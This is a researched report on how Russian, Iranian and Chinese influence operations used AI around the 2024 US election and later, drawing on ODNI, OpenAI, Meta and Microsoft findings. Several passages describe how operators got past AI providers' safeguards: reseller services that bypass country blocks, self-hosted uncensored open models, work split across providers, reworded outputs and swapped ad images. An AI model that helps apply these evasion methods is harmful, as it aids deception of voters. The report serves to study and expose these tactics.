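# US intelligence and industry findings on AI in foreign influence operations during the 2024 election

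## The four sources and what each could see

Russia, China and Iran all ran influence operations aimed at Americans before the US presidential election of 5 November 2024, in which Donald Trump defeated Kamala Harris. An influence operation is a coordinated, usually deceptive effort to shape what a foreign public believes or does. The 2024 race was the first US presidential race since generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video on request, became cheap and easy to use.

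The four sources are the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, and three companies: Microsoft, Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram) and OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT). All four reached a similar conclusion, that AI had so far added little to what these operations could do without it. Analysts call that addition "uplift", and it can refer to an operation's output, its reach or its ability to evade detection. The four often described the same operations from quite different evidence.

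### The Foreign Malign Influence Center

ODNI's public findings came through its Foreign Malign Influence Center (FMIC). Congress wrote the center into law in December 2019, and it began operating on 23 September 2022, according to ODNI's *Foreign Malign Influence Center* page. Under the U.S. Code's *Foreign Malign Influence Center* section, the center was to draw analysts from every intelligence agency, have access to all the government's intelligence on foreign malign influence, and serve as the main office for analyzing it. It had to give policymakers and Congress assessments and warnings, plus a report at least once a year.

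Congress defined foreign malign influence as a hostile effort to sway US policy, elections or public opinion, made by a "covered" foreign government, on its behalf or with its substantial support. The law names Russia, Iran, North Korea and China as covered countries, and the center's director can add others. The definition includes both overt and covert efforts, so it is broader than the usual meaning of "influence operation" and can include hostile propaganda that a state broadcaster airs under its own name.

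The center also housed the Election Threats Executive, a post created in 2019 to coordinate election work across the agencies. The post was a response to 2016, when the agencies learned of Russian activity but chose not to tell the public its full scope until after the vote, according to the Brennan Center's *To Protect Elections, Congress Must Rein in Intelligence Agency* (2026).

On 9 July 2024, Avril Haines, who led the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), promised "regular updates" in her *Statement from Director of National Intelligence Avril Haines on Recent Iranian Influence* (2024). ODNI released the first update that day and five more at 100, 60, 45, 30 and 15 days before the election. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps states protect their voting systems, lists them in *Election Threat Updates*. ODNI, the FBI and CISA also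 issued five joint statements on Iranian and Russian activity between 19 August and 4 November. The statute governing ODNI's Foreign Malign Influence Center doesn't require it to inform the public, so the updates were a choice by the people then in charge.

From the first briefing, officials used "influence" for efforts to shape an election's outcome or undermine democratic processes, and "interference" for efforts to disrupt the holding of the election, the recording of votes or the declaration of a winner (The Washington Times, 2024). ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Early September 2024* (2024) stated that analysts had seen no foreign actor trying to interfere, and everything ODNI published about AI that year concerns influence.

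### The judgment of 23 September 2024

At the July briefing, an official called AI "a malign influence accelerant", useful for tailoring fake content faster and more convincingly. Eleven weeks later, ODNI covered the subject most fully in its *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024). The analysts judged that generative AI was helping to "improve and accelerate aspects of foreign influence operations", but they had not so far seen it "revolutionize" them.

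Russia had generated the most AI content related to the election, in text, images, audio and video. The material included fakes of and about prominent Americans. It served Moscow's wider effort to help Trump and damage Harris and the Democrats, partly through conspiracy stories, and it played on divisive issues such as immigration. ODNI added that this content had been released and spread online to varying degrees, which suggests that the agencies knew of material few Americans had seen. Russia's ranking is based on output and leaves open how many people the content reached.

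Iranian actors used AI to help write social media posts and articles for websites posing as real news outlets. They targeted voters across the political spectrum in English and Spanish, focusing on the candidates and on polarizing issues such as the Israel-Gaza conflict.

China was using AI-generated news anchors, and fake accounts with AI-generated profile pictures, to shape global views of China and amplify American divisions over drug use, immigration and abortion. ODNI judged that it was not using AI "for any specific operations targeting U.S. election outcomes". Two weeks later, ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Early October 2024* (2024) reported that China was seeking to influence congressional races involving candidates of either party whom it saw as a threat to its core interests, especially over Taiwan. Taken together, the two updates mean that the agencies had not tied China's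 use of AI to its attempts to influence those races.

The September update also separated AI-generated content from AI-enhanced content, a distinction that later coverage often missed. AI-generated content comes wholly from a model, while AI-enhanced content is real or staged material altered with AI. Some fakes involve no AI. ODNI's example was a staged Russian video in which a woman claimed that Harris had injured her in a hit-and-run accident. Officials told reporters that the video had not used AI, according to CyberScoop's *Adversaries’ generative AI use isn’t fooling the masses*. ODNI mentioned it in the same sentence as altered videos of Harris's speeches, without specifying how those were altered. Counting every item in the update as a case of AI would overstate how many involved it.

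ODNI then said the risk depended on whether foreign actors could get past the restrictions built into many AI tools and remain undetected, develop sophisticated models of their own, and strategically target and distribute the resulting content. At the briefing that day, a senior official listed the same three factors and, according to CyberScoop, added, "Foreign actors are behind in each of these three areas."

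An operator who relies on a commercial chatbot may meet refusals, and the provider may notice the account and close it. An operator with its own capable model avoids both problems but needs the money, chips and engineers to build one. Neither approach helps much if the material doesn't reach its intended audience. The listed conditions therefore don't all have to hold, since evading a provider and building a model are alternative ways to get good material, while distribution matters in either case. The written update joins the conditions with "and", but the official said "or", as quoted by CyberScoop. The list also omits a cheaper option available by 2024, downloading an openly released model and running it privately, where no provider could monitor its use.

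Officials said little about why foreign actors were behind in using AI. One said that the quality was "not as believable as you might expect" and that various tools could often identify the fakes. This is reasonable evidence about the fakes the tools flagged but weaker evidence about all the fakes made, because the tools would miss any that were good enough to pass them. The agencies had other ways to find such material, including secret collection against the people making it, but outsiders cannot check how much they found that way.

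The officials declined to give details on scope and impact. They told reporters that such an analysis would in part require them to monitor social media activity that the First Amendment protects as free speech. Too many factors also drive voters for anyone to isolate the effect of one operation, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?*, which James Lindsay wrote after interviewing Jessica Brandt, the FMIC's director during the 2024 campaign. US government investigations have therefore concentrated on how common the operations are and how they work. ODNI's statement that AI had not revolutionized influence operations is likewise a judgment about methods and quality, and ODNI offered no measurement of the content's effect on opinions.

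### What the companies could see

ODNI's strength was intelligence about who sponsored an operation, what they wanted, and sometimes what they had planned or produced before the public saw it. The companies worked mostly from traces that operators left on commercial services.

OpenAI can see the prompts people enter into its models and the outputs they get. If an operator asks ChatGPT for a batch of comments in the voice of a Texas voter, the company has a record of both the request and the answer. No other source has such direct proof that an operation used AI, since the others must infer it from the finished product. But OpenAI can't see where the operator takes the text, so its investigators have to search for it on the open internet. They also can't see work done with a competitor's model or a downloaded one. The company published its findings mainly in threat reports in May and October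 2024, where it graded each operation's spread on the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure that starts at one community on one platform.

Meta sees accounts, their followers and their connections to each other on its own apps. It acts against what it calls coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB), the coordinated use of fake accounts to mislead people about who is behind them. Because this test concerns conduct, Meta can remove a network without establishing whether its posts are false or whether a model wrote them. Its quarterly threat reports and its December 2024 review of the year's elections are therefore better evidence of audience size than of how operators made the content. Meta's records don't cover activity on X, Telegram or free-standing websites. Follower counts are also limited evidence, because some followers may be fake and the real ones may not have believed what they read.

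The Microsoft Threat Analysis Center (MTAC) follows named groups over months and across platforms, so it can connect a video to the website that first carried it and the accounts that spread it. For example, Microsoft had reported earlier in September that paid actors performed in the hit-and-run video and that a fake news outlet created by Russian influence actors spread it, and the intelligence officials' account agreed. MTAC published five reports on the election. In the spring, Microsoft's *Russian US election interference targets support for Ukraine after slow start* reported that actors linked to the Chinese state were using generative AI to "create and enhance images, memes, and videos", and that activity from Iran was limited. MTAC lacks OpenAI's log of prompts and Meta's private account data, so it generally has to judge the use of AI from the finished item, and reach from figures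 that anyone can see.

| Source | Main evidence | Blind spot | Main publications on the 2024 election |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODNI (FMIC) | Intelligence on sponsors, aims and planned content | Scope and impact among Americans; outsiders cannot inspect the evidence | Six updates, July to October; five joint statements with the FBI and CISA |
| Microsoft (MTAC) | Behavior of named groups across sites and platforms | Prompts; private account data on other companies' platforms | Five election reports |
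| OpenAI | Prompts and outputs on its own models | Other models; most of what happens after posting | Threat reports of May and October |
| Meta | Accounts, followers and networks on its own apps | How operators made the content; activity elsewhere | Quarterly threat reports; December review of elections |

At the September briefing, a second ODNI official described exchanges with technology companies about adversaries' tactics and ways to authenticate and attribute content, calling them "a helpful place for us to compare notes". When ODNI and a company name the same culprit, one may have learned it from the other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be. OpenAI and Microsoft also sell generative AI, which gives them a reason to welcome the finding that its misuse achieved little.

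### The end of the center and the 2026 midterms

ODNI's role in this arrangement did not last. On 20 August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, Trump's second-term director of national intelligence, announced a reorganization that would cut her office to about 1,300 people, from nearly 2,000 that February. Axios reported in *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* that the FMIC would lose 19 staff and merge into the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for the whole intelligence community. Some of the FMIC's duties went to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, also part of ODNI.

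Gabbard's office, ODNI, argued in its *Fact Sheet* that the FMIC was redundant because the two receiving offices already monitored foreign influence, and that the change would save at least $7 million a year. More seriously, it accused the previous administration of using the center and its predecessors to justify suppressing speech and censoring political opponents. As its example, ODNI cited contacts with Twitter, Facebook and Google in October 2020 about the New York Post's story on Hunter Biden's laptop. Those contacts took place during Trump's first term, two years before the FMIC opened, and ODNI attributed them to the Election Threats Executive.

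The critics replied in *What Just Happened?*, an article in Just Security, an online journal of law and policy. They argued that the center had never recommended censoring a source or told citizens what to believe, and that it had publicized Iran's efforts against Trump as readily as Russia's efforts for him. They also called it the last federal body dedicated to this work, after the administration had closed related units at the State Department, Homeland Security, the FBI and the Justice Department. The 2024 updates support the critics, because the texts describe what foreign governments were doing and ask no platform to remove anything. But the updates don't show what officials told companies in private, which was the subject of ODNI's complaint.

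The center's statute allows the director to terminate it only after 31 December 2028, and only after explaining to Congress which offices will take over its functions. ODNI did not formally abolish the center, but moved its work and described the change as "refocusing" the center.

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were the first national test of the new arrangement. Nextgov's *Annual intelligence assessment doesn’t address foreign threats to US elections* (2026) reported that the annual worldwide threat assessment in March omitted foreign threats to US elections for the first time in nearly a decade. By May, two officials shared the role of Election Threats Executive, and a spokesperson promised briefings "on par with efforts traditionally carried out during election years", according to Nextgov's *ODNI assigns two officials to lead intelligence coordination on election threats* (2026).

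On 2 July, the House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2026) complained in a letter to ODNI's acting director that a pre-election threat report due by 7 May had not arrived. They also complained that ODNI had still not published its assessment of foreign threats to the 2024 election, dated 21 January 2025, although the law required a public version within 60 days of the end of an election cycle. The assessment was still unpublished in late September 2026, so ODNI's public account of the 2024 election consists almost entirely of what it wrote before voting ended.

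The evidence suggests that no federal body issued public updates like those of 2024 before the 2026 midterms. *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (Matishak, 2026) reports that officials told congressional staff in September 2026 that they would write two more classified reports before the vote but release no further declassified information or warnings to the public. Trump had released some election intelligence in a televised address in July, but he used it to argue that voting systems were vulnerable and that China had acquired voter data, according to Just Security's *An Initial Readout of Trump’s Election-Interference Speech*. The address was not a running account of operations against the midterms. The September plan does not rule out a single late notice from the FBI or CISA, and two of the five joint statements in 2024 came out in the last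 four days before the vote.

The public learned of the agencies' findings only second-hand. In October the agencies sent Congress a classified assessment, and two senior Democrats, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, described parts of it to reporters. They said it found that Russia was using AI tools to spread disinformation and undermine trust in candidates and the elections, according to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026), which relayed a Politico interview. *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026) noted that the two lawmakers did report better access under Jay Clayton, the new director. Election officials outside Washington were worse off. Two days before the vote, CNN reported that the channels for warning them of foreign threats were at their weakest since 2016, as quoted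 in Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026).

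## Russian operations: staged videos, altered speeches and AI-written news

### Two videos about Kamala Harris

One of the most widely seen Russian fakes of 2024 was a video made with little more than an actor and a camera. In it, a woman falsely claimed that Kamala Harris had left her paralyzed in a 2011 hit-and-run. Microsoft and ODNI both judged the video to be staged, and Microsoft attributed it to Storm-1516, its name for a Russian group that spreads staged videos through fake news sites and sympathetic accounts. The group ran the story on a days-old website posing as a San Francisco news outlet, according to Microsoft's *MTAC Election Report 4*. Accounts with as many as half a million followers shared it, and posts with the video drew 7 million views on X alone, the Daily Herald reported.

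An AI-altered video of Harris reached far fewer people than the hit-and-run video, which received millions of impressions. In mid-September, Russian-language accounts on X and Telegram posted a clip with AI-generated audio in which she seemed to say that Trump had refused to "even die with dignity", a reference to the attempts on his life. It received tens of thousands of views on X after a correspondent for the Russian state broadcaster RT posted it on 23 September, according to Microsoft's *Russia, Iran, and China continue influence campaigns in final weeks* (2024). Microsoft's analysts compared the two figures and concluded that simpler techniques had so far reached many more people than AI had.

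The gap is about a hundredfold, but AI is only one of several differences between the two videos. The staged video alleged a secret hit-and-run from thirteen years earlier, which no recording could disprove, while anyone could check the altered clip against the original. The staged video was also published on a news site created for it and promoted by several very large accounts. The altered clip started on Russian-language accounts that few American voters would follow. It might have done much better if Storm-1516's distributors had promoted it.

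The comparison also uses one of the group's biggest successes. On 25 September, Storm-1516 released a staged interview in which a supposed park ranger accused Harris of killing an endangered rhinoceros in Zambia. Microsoft called it "clearly scripted and unconvincing" and gave no audience figure. A fair test would compare many videos of each kind, with similar stories and distributors.

The websites around a video sometimes used AI even when the video itself did not. The security company Recorded Future uses the name CopyCop for a network of fake news sites linked to Storm-1516. It reported in *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024) that the network had registered 120 new websites between 10 and 12 May 2024 to cover the US election. The operators used AI to rewrite articles from American and Russian outlets and published them under more than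 1,000 invented author profiles. By early June this material had attracted little or no attention on social media. But a fake scandal looks more credible on a site full of ordinary news, and AI let the operators produce more of that news with little effort, a benefit that a single video's view count doesn't capture. Nothing published ties AI-written text to the San Francisco site.

### The video about Tim Walz

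On 16 October 2024, a four-minute video appeared on X in which a man calling himself Matthew Metro accused Tim Walz, Harris's running mate, of sexually assaulting him at the Minnesota high school where Walz had taught. The Washington Post found the real Matthew Metro, a former student of the school, in Hawaii. He said he was not the man in the video and had never met Walz, according to the Post's story, reprinted in the Anchorage Daily News (2024).

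The original post drew little attention for several hours. Then an anonymous account associated with the QAnon conspiracy theory repackaged the video, and its post gathered more than 5.4 million views in 22 hours before it disappeared. Microsoft gave a similar figure, nearly 5 million views in under 24 hours, but attributed it to "the initial video". If the Post's reconstruction is right, most of the audience came through the QAnon account. The Post could not establish whether the account's operator was connected to the people who made the video.

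According to OPB's *Russia is behind viral disinformation targeting Walz, intelligence official says* (2024), outside researchers had already linked the video to Russia when an ODNI official made the first federal attribution, speaking to reporters on 22 October. ODNI's written update, *Election Security Update as of Late October 2024* (2024), cited "newly available intelligence" that Russian influence actors had manufactured and amplified the accusation. A day later, Microsoft attributed the video to Storm-1516 with moderate confidence. Microsoft's analysts could have read ODNI's finding first, so the two attributions may not be fully independent.

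Neither ODNI nor Microsoft established how the video was made. ODNI mentioned "several indicators of manipulation" consistent with earlier Russian efforts, and Microsoft noted that researchers disagreed about the type and degree of manipulation. The disagreement appears in the Post's story and in two fact-checks, *Deepfake or cheapfake?* (Williams, 2024) and *AI-Generated Video Does NOT Provide Authentic Claim About Purported Sexual Assault Allegation* (Payne, 2024).

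| Who examined the video | Finding | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Hany Farid, University of California, Berkeley | Face and lips show no sign of AI; slight signs in the audio; probably an impersonator | Anchorage Daily News; Williams |
| Siwei Lyu, University at Buffalo | No clear evidence of AI; face swap or lip-syncing unlikely | Anchorage Daily News |
| Oren Etzioni, TrueMedia | Footage probably real; significant evidence of altered audio | Anchorage Daily News |
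| Andrew Lensen, Victoria University of Wellington | Probably a deepfake, judging by merging teeth, odd eyebrow movements and abrupt cuts | Williams |
| Several automated detection tools | AI-generated | Payne |

A real man with an altered voice would fit most of what Farid, Lyu and Etzioni found. It would explain Lensen's observations less well, though Farid attributed the visible distortions to compression. Lensen warned that the low resolution made a firm answer difficult and that forgers often lower the quality to hide their work. Finding no traces of AI is therefore weaker evidence against its use here than it would be in a sharp video.

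How the Walz video was made matters because Microsoft discussed it in the same report that found simple fakes generally did better than AI. If an impersonator spoke to a camera, the video is another successful staged fake and supports that finding. If the man was AI-generated, an AI fake did nearly as well as the biggest staged videos, and the finding no longer holds for the autumn as a whole. An actor with an AI-altered voice would neither support nor contradict it. Whatever the method, much of the video's success seems to have come from its use of details from a real person's life and from an account with a large, receptive audience.

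### Doppelganger, from forged news sites to a set of campaigns

Doppelganger, a long-running Russian campaign, relied on volume. It forges the websites of real news outlets and tries to draw readers to the forgeries through ads and fake accounts. Its main purpose is to weaken support for Ukraine, which was also the subject of most of what OpenAI and Meta saw in 2024.

OpenAI's *Operation "Doppelganger"* (2024) describes four clusters of accounts that divided the work. One generated short comments in five languages for X and the meme site 9GAG. The others translated Russian articles into English and French, wrote and corrected articles in French, and turned a German-language site's content into short Facebook posts. The operators also asked for cartoons of European politicians, but the models refused to generate them.

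Meta's evidence came from ads. Franklin, Torrey and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Threat Report*, described one ad, aimed at France, that the operators tried to run several times with the same text and a different picture of a wine glass, each probably AI-generated. A new picture can get past a system that recognizes images it has already blocked, so the operators wanted AI to help them evade detection. It helped them little, since Meta caught most of the ads before they ran or within hours, and the pictures had obvious defects. Franklin and colleagues also reported that Doppelganger appeared to use AI for posts and translations, but they cited public reports for this, including OpenAI's, so the two companies' findings on those uses are not fully independent.

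The text did no better than the ads. A typical post on 9GAG received 5 to 10 upvotes, mostly from the campaign's own accounts, and 15 to 200 downvotes. Posts on X had around 1,000 shares but no likes or replies, which OpenAI took as a sign of fake amplification. AI let the operators write more posts in more languages, but real readers mostly ignored or mocked them.

The actors behind Doppelganger have since spread their work across several campaigns. According to Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (August 2026), the old high-volume advertising stopped suddenly in late January 2026. It resumed in March with attacks on Hungary's Tisza party before the country's election, and returned to France and Germany in late May. Alongside it, the Social Design Agency, a Russian IT and public relations company that Meta had tied to Doppelganger in 2022, ran smaller networks built around invented news brands.

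A second organization, ANO Dialog, has taken a larger role. The Moscow city government founded it in 2019, and the US Justice Department had linked it to Doppelganger's early infrastructure. One of its networks targeted Armenia's parliamentary election of June 2026 with AI-generated personas and videos that reused the same invented faces. About 9,600 accounts followed its Facebook Pages and 10,400 its Instagram accounts. Another network, whose targets included the United States, promoted favorable coverage of the Kremlin envoy Kirill Dmitriev while surveying Americans on whether they viewed him positively. Such surveys could give the operators some measure of their effect on opinion, which the 2024 reports lacked.

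Meta found generative AI in every influence network described in its August report. It still identified the networks by their behavior and technical traces, so better personas had not yet done much to protect the operators on Meta's apps.

### Stop News, seen from both ends

Meta's report for the second quarter of 2024 also covered a smaller Russian network, which OpenAI later named Stop News. Meta removed 20 Facebook accounts, 14 Pages and nine Instagram accounts, which together had about 2,100 followers. The network had spent around $2,800 on ads. Its fake news sites carried what Meta judged to be AI summaries of articles from outlets such as Fox News and Deutsche Welle. On YouTube, AI-generated newsreaders criticized President Biden and the Democrats for sending aid to Ukraine.

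OpenAI's investigators used technical indicators from Meta's report to find the ChatGPT accounts behind some of the material, which confirmed Meta's inference about AI. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2024) describes English and French articles for the websites, short comments for X, and cartoon-style pictures made with DALL·E, the company's image generator. The same accounts were used to write advertising copy for businesses around St. Petersburg, which suggested that a marketing company was doing influence work on the side. OpenAI could not tell whether any of the comments had reached Facebook or Instagram before Meta's takedown.

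Most of the network's accounts on X had fewer than 100 followers. Its one apparent success was a set of "information partnerships" with a church in Yorkshire, a school in Wales and other local bodies, which were announced on those organizations' own websites. OpenAI counted them as contact with real communities. A year later it withdrew that judgment and lowered the operation's impact rating, because VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, and other researchers had found that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators seem to have used technical flaws in the websites to post the notices themselves.

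By then Stop News was back. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reports that the operators had ChatGPT write video scripts, break them into short pieces and produce a prompt for each piece, apparently for another company's video model, which OpenAI could not identify. This is direct evidence that a Russian operation divided its work among AI providers, so that no single provider could see all of it. Views of the TikTok videos ranged from 87 to 63,300.

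### Why OpenAI counted no Russian election network

ODNI ranked Russia first for AI election content in September 2024. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) listed four networks that the company had disrupted since January and that had posted at least some election content. None of them was Russian. One was Iranian, and another posted about Rwanda's election. An Israeli company ran the third, which briefly commented on India's election. The fourth originated in the United States and mostly praised Azerbaijan, but it also commented on American and European politics.

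Part of the mismatch comes from what OpenAI counted as election content. In May 2024 it had reported on Russian accounts that generated Telegram comments in the voices of invented Americans from both sides of politics. The comments covered immigration, economic hardship and the case against aiding Ukraine, according to OpenAI's *Bad Grammar* (2024). The four do not include that network or Stop News, whose newsreaders attacked Biden while he was still a candidate. A broader definition could have included both, but OpenAI would still have had very little Russian material, since the Telegram operation used about a dozen accounts and hardly anyone replied to them.

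ODNI and OpenAI also measured different things. ODNI ranked countries by output, while OpenAI counted networks it had caught using its own models. The Russian networks had used those models for text, code and still images. A voice cloned with another company's tool would add to ODNI's total but would not appear in OpenAI's records.

Some Russian operators also had their own AI tools. On 31 December 2024, the US government sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organization founded by the nationalist thinker Aleksandr Dugin. According to the US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere*, the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, directed and funded the center's work against the election. The center built a server to host generative AI tools and the content they produced. The GRU helped pay for the server, rent on the apartment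 that housed it, and a network of at least 100 websites that imitated news outlets.

The U.S. Treasury also alleged that the center manipulated a video to make baseless accusations against a vice-presidential candidate. Treasury did not name the candidate, but the description fits the Walz video. It listed the manipulation separately from the center's use of generative AI, which suggests the center may have used another method.

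The sanctions notice only partly supports the self-hosting explanation. According to the notice, the center used the server to avoid foreign web-hosting services that would block its activities. Web hosts are not AI providers, so the notice alone doesn't establish that the center was avoiding companies like OpenAI.

In October 2024, the Washington Post described documents about John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow who ran dozens of fake news sites. Some of the GRU's payments to him came after his sites began having trouble accessing Western AI systems that spring and he needed an AI generator, according to a passage of the Post's story quoted by the blog Joe.My.God. (2024). A new server went into service that summer, and Dougan met frequently with the center's director and a GRU officer, according to the Post's story as reprinted in the Sun Journal. On this account, the private system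 came within months of the trouble with Western providers and before the most viral videos about Harris.

Recorded Future (2025) found two uncensored versions of Llama 3, a model that Meta had released for anyone to download, and judged that CopyCop was probably using them to write articles. Both versions are small enough to run on a single good graphics card. ODNI's three conditions omit this cheaper option of running an existing model privately. Recorded Future reported the finding as new in September 2025, so it doesn't establish which model was on the server a year earlier.

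Self-hosting is a well-supported explanation for the network around Storm-1516, but it cannot explain the whole mismatch because other Russian operators kept using ChatGPT. One of Doppelganger's clusters had reached OpenAI's models through a service designed to help Russian customers bypass the company's country restrictions, and other operators may have done the same without being caught. Bitdefender reported that in 2026 OpenAI banned another cluster, very likely Russian, that used ChatGPT to promote a supposed research institute. Neither the Treasury nor ODNI has published figures on how much content came from private servers, so the share of the mismatch that self-hosting explains is unknown.

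On 23 October 2024, Microsoft reported that during the previous month it had observed Russian actors integrating generative AI into their US election work. The practice was older, since Recorded Future had found AI-written election sites in June and ODNI had ranked Russia first for AI-generated election content by 23 September. Here too, outsiders may have missed some of the AI use, because a rewritten news article stands out much less in finished material than a false Harris quotation.

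Storm-1516, the group behind the best-known example of a successful fake made without AI, now uses AI more openly. By August 2026 it was using deepfakes and manipulated voices against Raphaël Glucksmann, a likely contender in France's 2027 presidential election, according to the OECD's *AI-Driven Russian Disinformation Campaign Targets French Presidential Candidate* (2026).

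## Iranian and Chinese operations: fake news sites and invented personas

### Storm-2035, one network found in stages

Storm-2035, an Iranian network of websites posing as US news outlets, attracted far less attention than the Russian videos about Harris and Walz. But it is the case where the sources' accounts match most closely, because three companies each found a different part of the network and explained how one discovery led to the next.

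Microsoft's *Iran steps into US election 2024 with cyber-enabled influence operations* (9 August 2024) describes four websites aimed at opposite ends of American politics. Nio Thinker catered to liberals and called Trump an "opioid-pilled elephant in the MAGA china shop". Savannah Time posed as a conservative local outlet in Georgia. EvenPolitics had already covered the 2022 midterms and was publishing about ten articles a week. All four belonged to a wider campaign, active since at least 2020, with more than a dozen sites in English, French, Spanish and Arabic.

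The pages' source code and signs in the articles suggested to Microsoft that the operators used AI tools to write headlines and keywords and to reword articles copied from American publications. The rewording hid the articles' sources and helped draw visitors from search engines. Microsoft saw no significant promotion of the sites on social media.

OpenAI used that report to find the ChatGPT accounts behind some of the material, and announced a week later that it had banned them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024) lists five websites, including the three that Microsoft had named. The operators used ChatGPT to write articles for these sites. OpenAI added in October that the articles were typically 700 to 900 words long. The operators also used ChatGPT to write short comments in English and Spanish for more than a dozen X accounts and one Instagram account. Some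 of the X accounts posed as progressives and others as conservatives, and the operation produced both #DumpKamala and #DumpTrump posts. The operators sometimes asked ChatGPT to reword other users' comments, and they mixed political posts with posts about beauty and fashion.

OpenAI found no sign that the articles were shared on social media, which may explain why Microsoft had not reported the X accounts. Investigators who start from a website normally look for accounts that link to it, and these apparently did not. OpenAI could connect the articles to the accounts because it had records of the same operators requesting text for both. Most of the posts it found had few or no likes, shares or comments.

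After OpenAI shared its findings, a Meta spokesperson said the company had deactivated the network's Instagram account, which posed as a supporter of Scottish independence, and linked it to a 2021 Iranian campaign aimed at Scotland, according to Axios' *OpenAI deactivates ChatGPT accounts linked to Iranian disinformation operation* (2024).

Meta removed eight Facebook accounts and 126 Instagram accounts belonging to that earlier campaign in December 2021. OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024) wrongly dates the takedown to December 2022, as does one passage of OpenAI's October report, although another passage gives 2021. Meta's *Recapping Our 2021 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Enforcements* (2022), published in January 2022, already lists the takedown among the December 2021 removals.

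Meta had traced the 2021 network to people in Iran, some of whom had a background in teaching English as a foreign language. The National (2022) reported that some of the network's accounts already used profile pictures that were probably AI-generated. If similar people ran Storm-2035, they could have written English comments without ChatGPT, and ChatGPT's main benefit would have been more text for less work. The engagement figures show no matching gain in reach.

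ODNI never named Storm-2035 in its election updates. The Iranian activity in its September update fits the network in languages, political range and main topics, but the match is an inference. ODNI's analysts may have had other networks in mind too, since its *Election Security Update as of Late-July 2024* (2024) had described Iran as relying on "vast webs of online personas and propaganda mills". The FBI and CISA's public warning of 18 October, *Just So You Know* (2024), provides a firmer link to the government's account because, according to Microsoft's *Lead-up to Election Day 2024* (2024), it covered the fake news sites from Microsoft's August report.

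ODNI also assessed Iran's motive, which the companies could not determine from their records. In July it reported that Tehran was trying to influence the presidential race, probably to avoid an outcome it thought would raise tensions with the United States. By October ODNI said outright that Iran preferred Harris. Storm-2035 attacked both candidates, which fits Iran's other aim of stoking discord among Americans better than it fits a preference for Harris.

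### After the exposure

In late October, after the exposure and the bans, Microsoft reported that each website was still publishing about eight articles a week. It did not specify how the operators were writing them. OpenAI said one ChatGPT user had asked for an article arguing that the exposure by Microsoft proved Iranian cyber operations had more impact than Russia's or China's. OpenAI did not find the article online.

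The operators also kept returning to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025) describes five more banned accounts. One operator had used ChatGPT to write for both a French-language site in Storm-2035 and the International Union of Virtual Media, an Iranian operation that analysts had treated as separate. The operator appeared to reword ChatGPT's text before publishing it, possibly to evade detection, but OpenAI could still match the two versions by their meaning. The X account of another site, al-Sarira, had 157 followers. Some of the banned accounts were used mostly for English and Spanish teaching materials, which recalls the people Meta had found in 2021.

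By June 2025 the operators were posting comments generated with ChatGPT only on X, and OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) suggests they were trying harder to keep different parts of the work separate. They wrote their prompts in Persian and usually asked for a dozen posts at a time. A typical post had 150 to 350 views and no likes, shares or replies. According to Meta's *Q1 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025), the company followed a lead from Google's threat analysts and removed a network linked to Storm-2035 before it could build a real audience.

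Other Iranian networks have since gained larger followings. In late 2025 Meta disrupted one with about 300 accounts and pages. About 41,000 accounts followed its Instagram personas, but real users barely engaged with them, The Record reported. In August 2026 Meta announced that it had removed 35 accounts that had used AI to target Americans with political posts, including anti-Republican memes, according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026). The operators posed as activists, students and graphic designers in Washington, San Diego and Atlanta. About 79,400 accounts followed them on Instagram, according to Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas* (2026). That apparent audience is much larger than any reported for Storm-2035, but the figure does not show how much AI helped attract it.

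### The hack of the Trump campaign

Iran's most consequential operation of the 2024 campaign depended on breaking into accounts. In June, a hacking group run by the intelligence unit of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps used a former senior adviser's compromised email account to write to a high-ranking official on a presidential campaign. Microsoft, which calls the group Mint Sandstorm, reported that the message contained what looked like a forwarded email, with a link that passed through a site the hackers controlled.

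In August, ODNI, the FBI and CISA said that Iran had sought access to people close to both parties' presidential campaigns. On 18 September, the agencies added that Iranian hackers had sent material stolen from Trump's campaign to people then associated with Biden's campaign and to US news organizations. According to Microsoft, the Justice Department announced charges against three members of the Revolutionary Guard's cyber operation on 27 September.

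The stolen Trump campaign documents had value because they were real and private. A chatbot could write articles attacking Trump, but it could not supply those documents. AI might have helped the hackers write a convincing email, but Microsoft did not mention AI in its account of the phishing. OpenAI did catch a different group, with reported ties to the Revolutionary Guard, using ChatGPT to research software flaws and debug code.

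Iran had used a similar approach in 2020. Its hackers obtained details from a US voter registration database, and its operators used some of those details in a campaign that falsely suggested people had cast fraudulent ballots, according to Microsoft's *Nation-states engage in US-focused influence operations ahead of US presidential election* (2024). An assessment of Iran's threat to the election based only on its AI content would therefore omit what most concerned US officials.

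### Whether China or Russia used AI more

Microsoft and ODNI appear to disagree about how China's use of AI compares with Russia's. In April 2024, Microsoft wrote that China's increasing use of AI in election-related campaigns "is where it diverges from Russia". Five months later, ODNI judged that Russia had generated the most AI content related to the US election.

Some of the difference may come from timing. CopyCop registered its election sites in May, after Microsoft's report, and in the autumn Microsoft described new Russian uses of AI. The measures also differed. ODNI ranked by output, while Microsoft described how Chinese actors worked and gave no totals.

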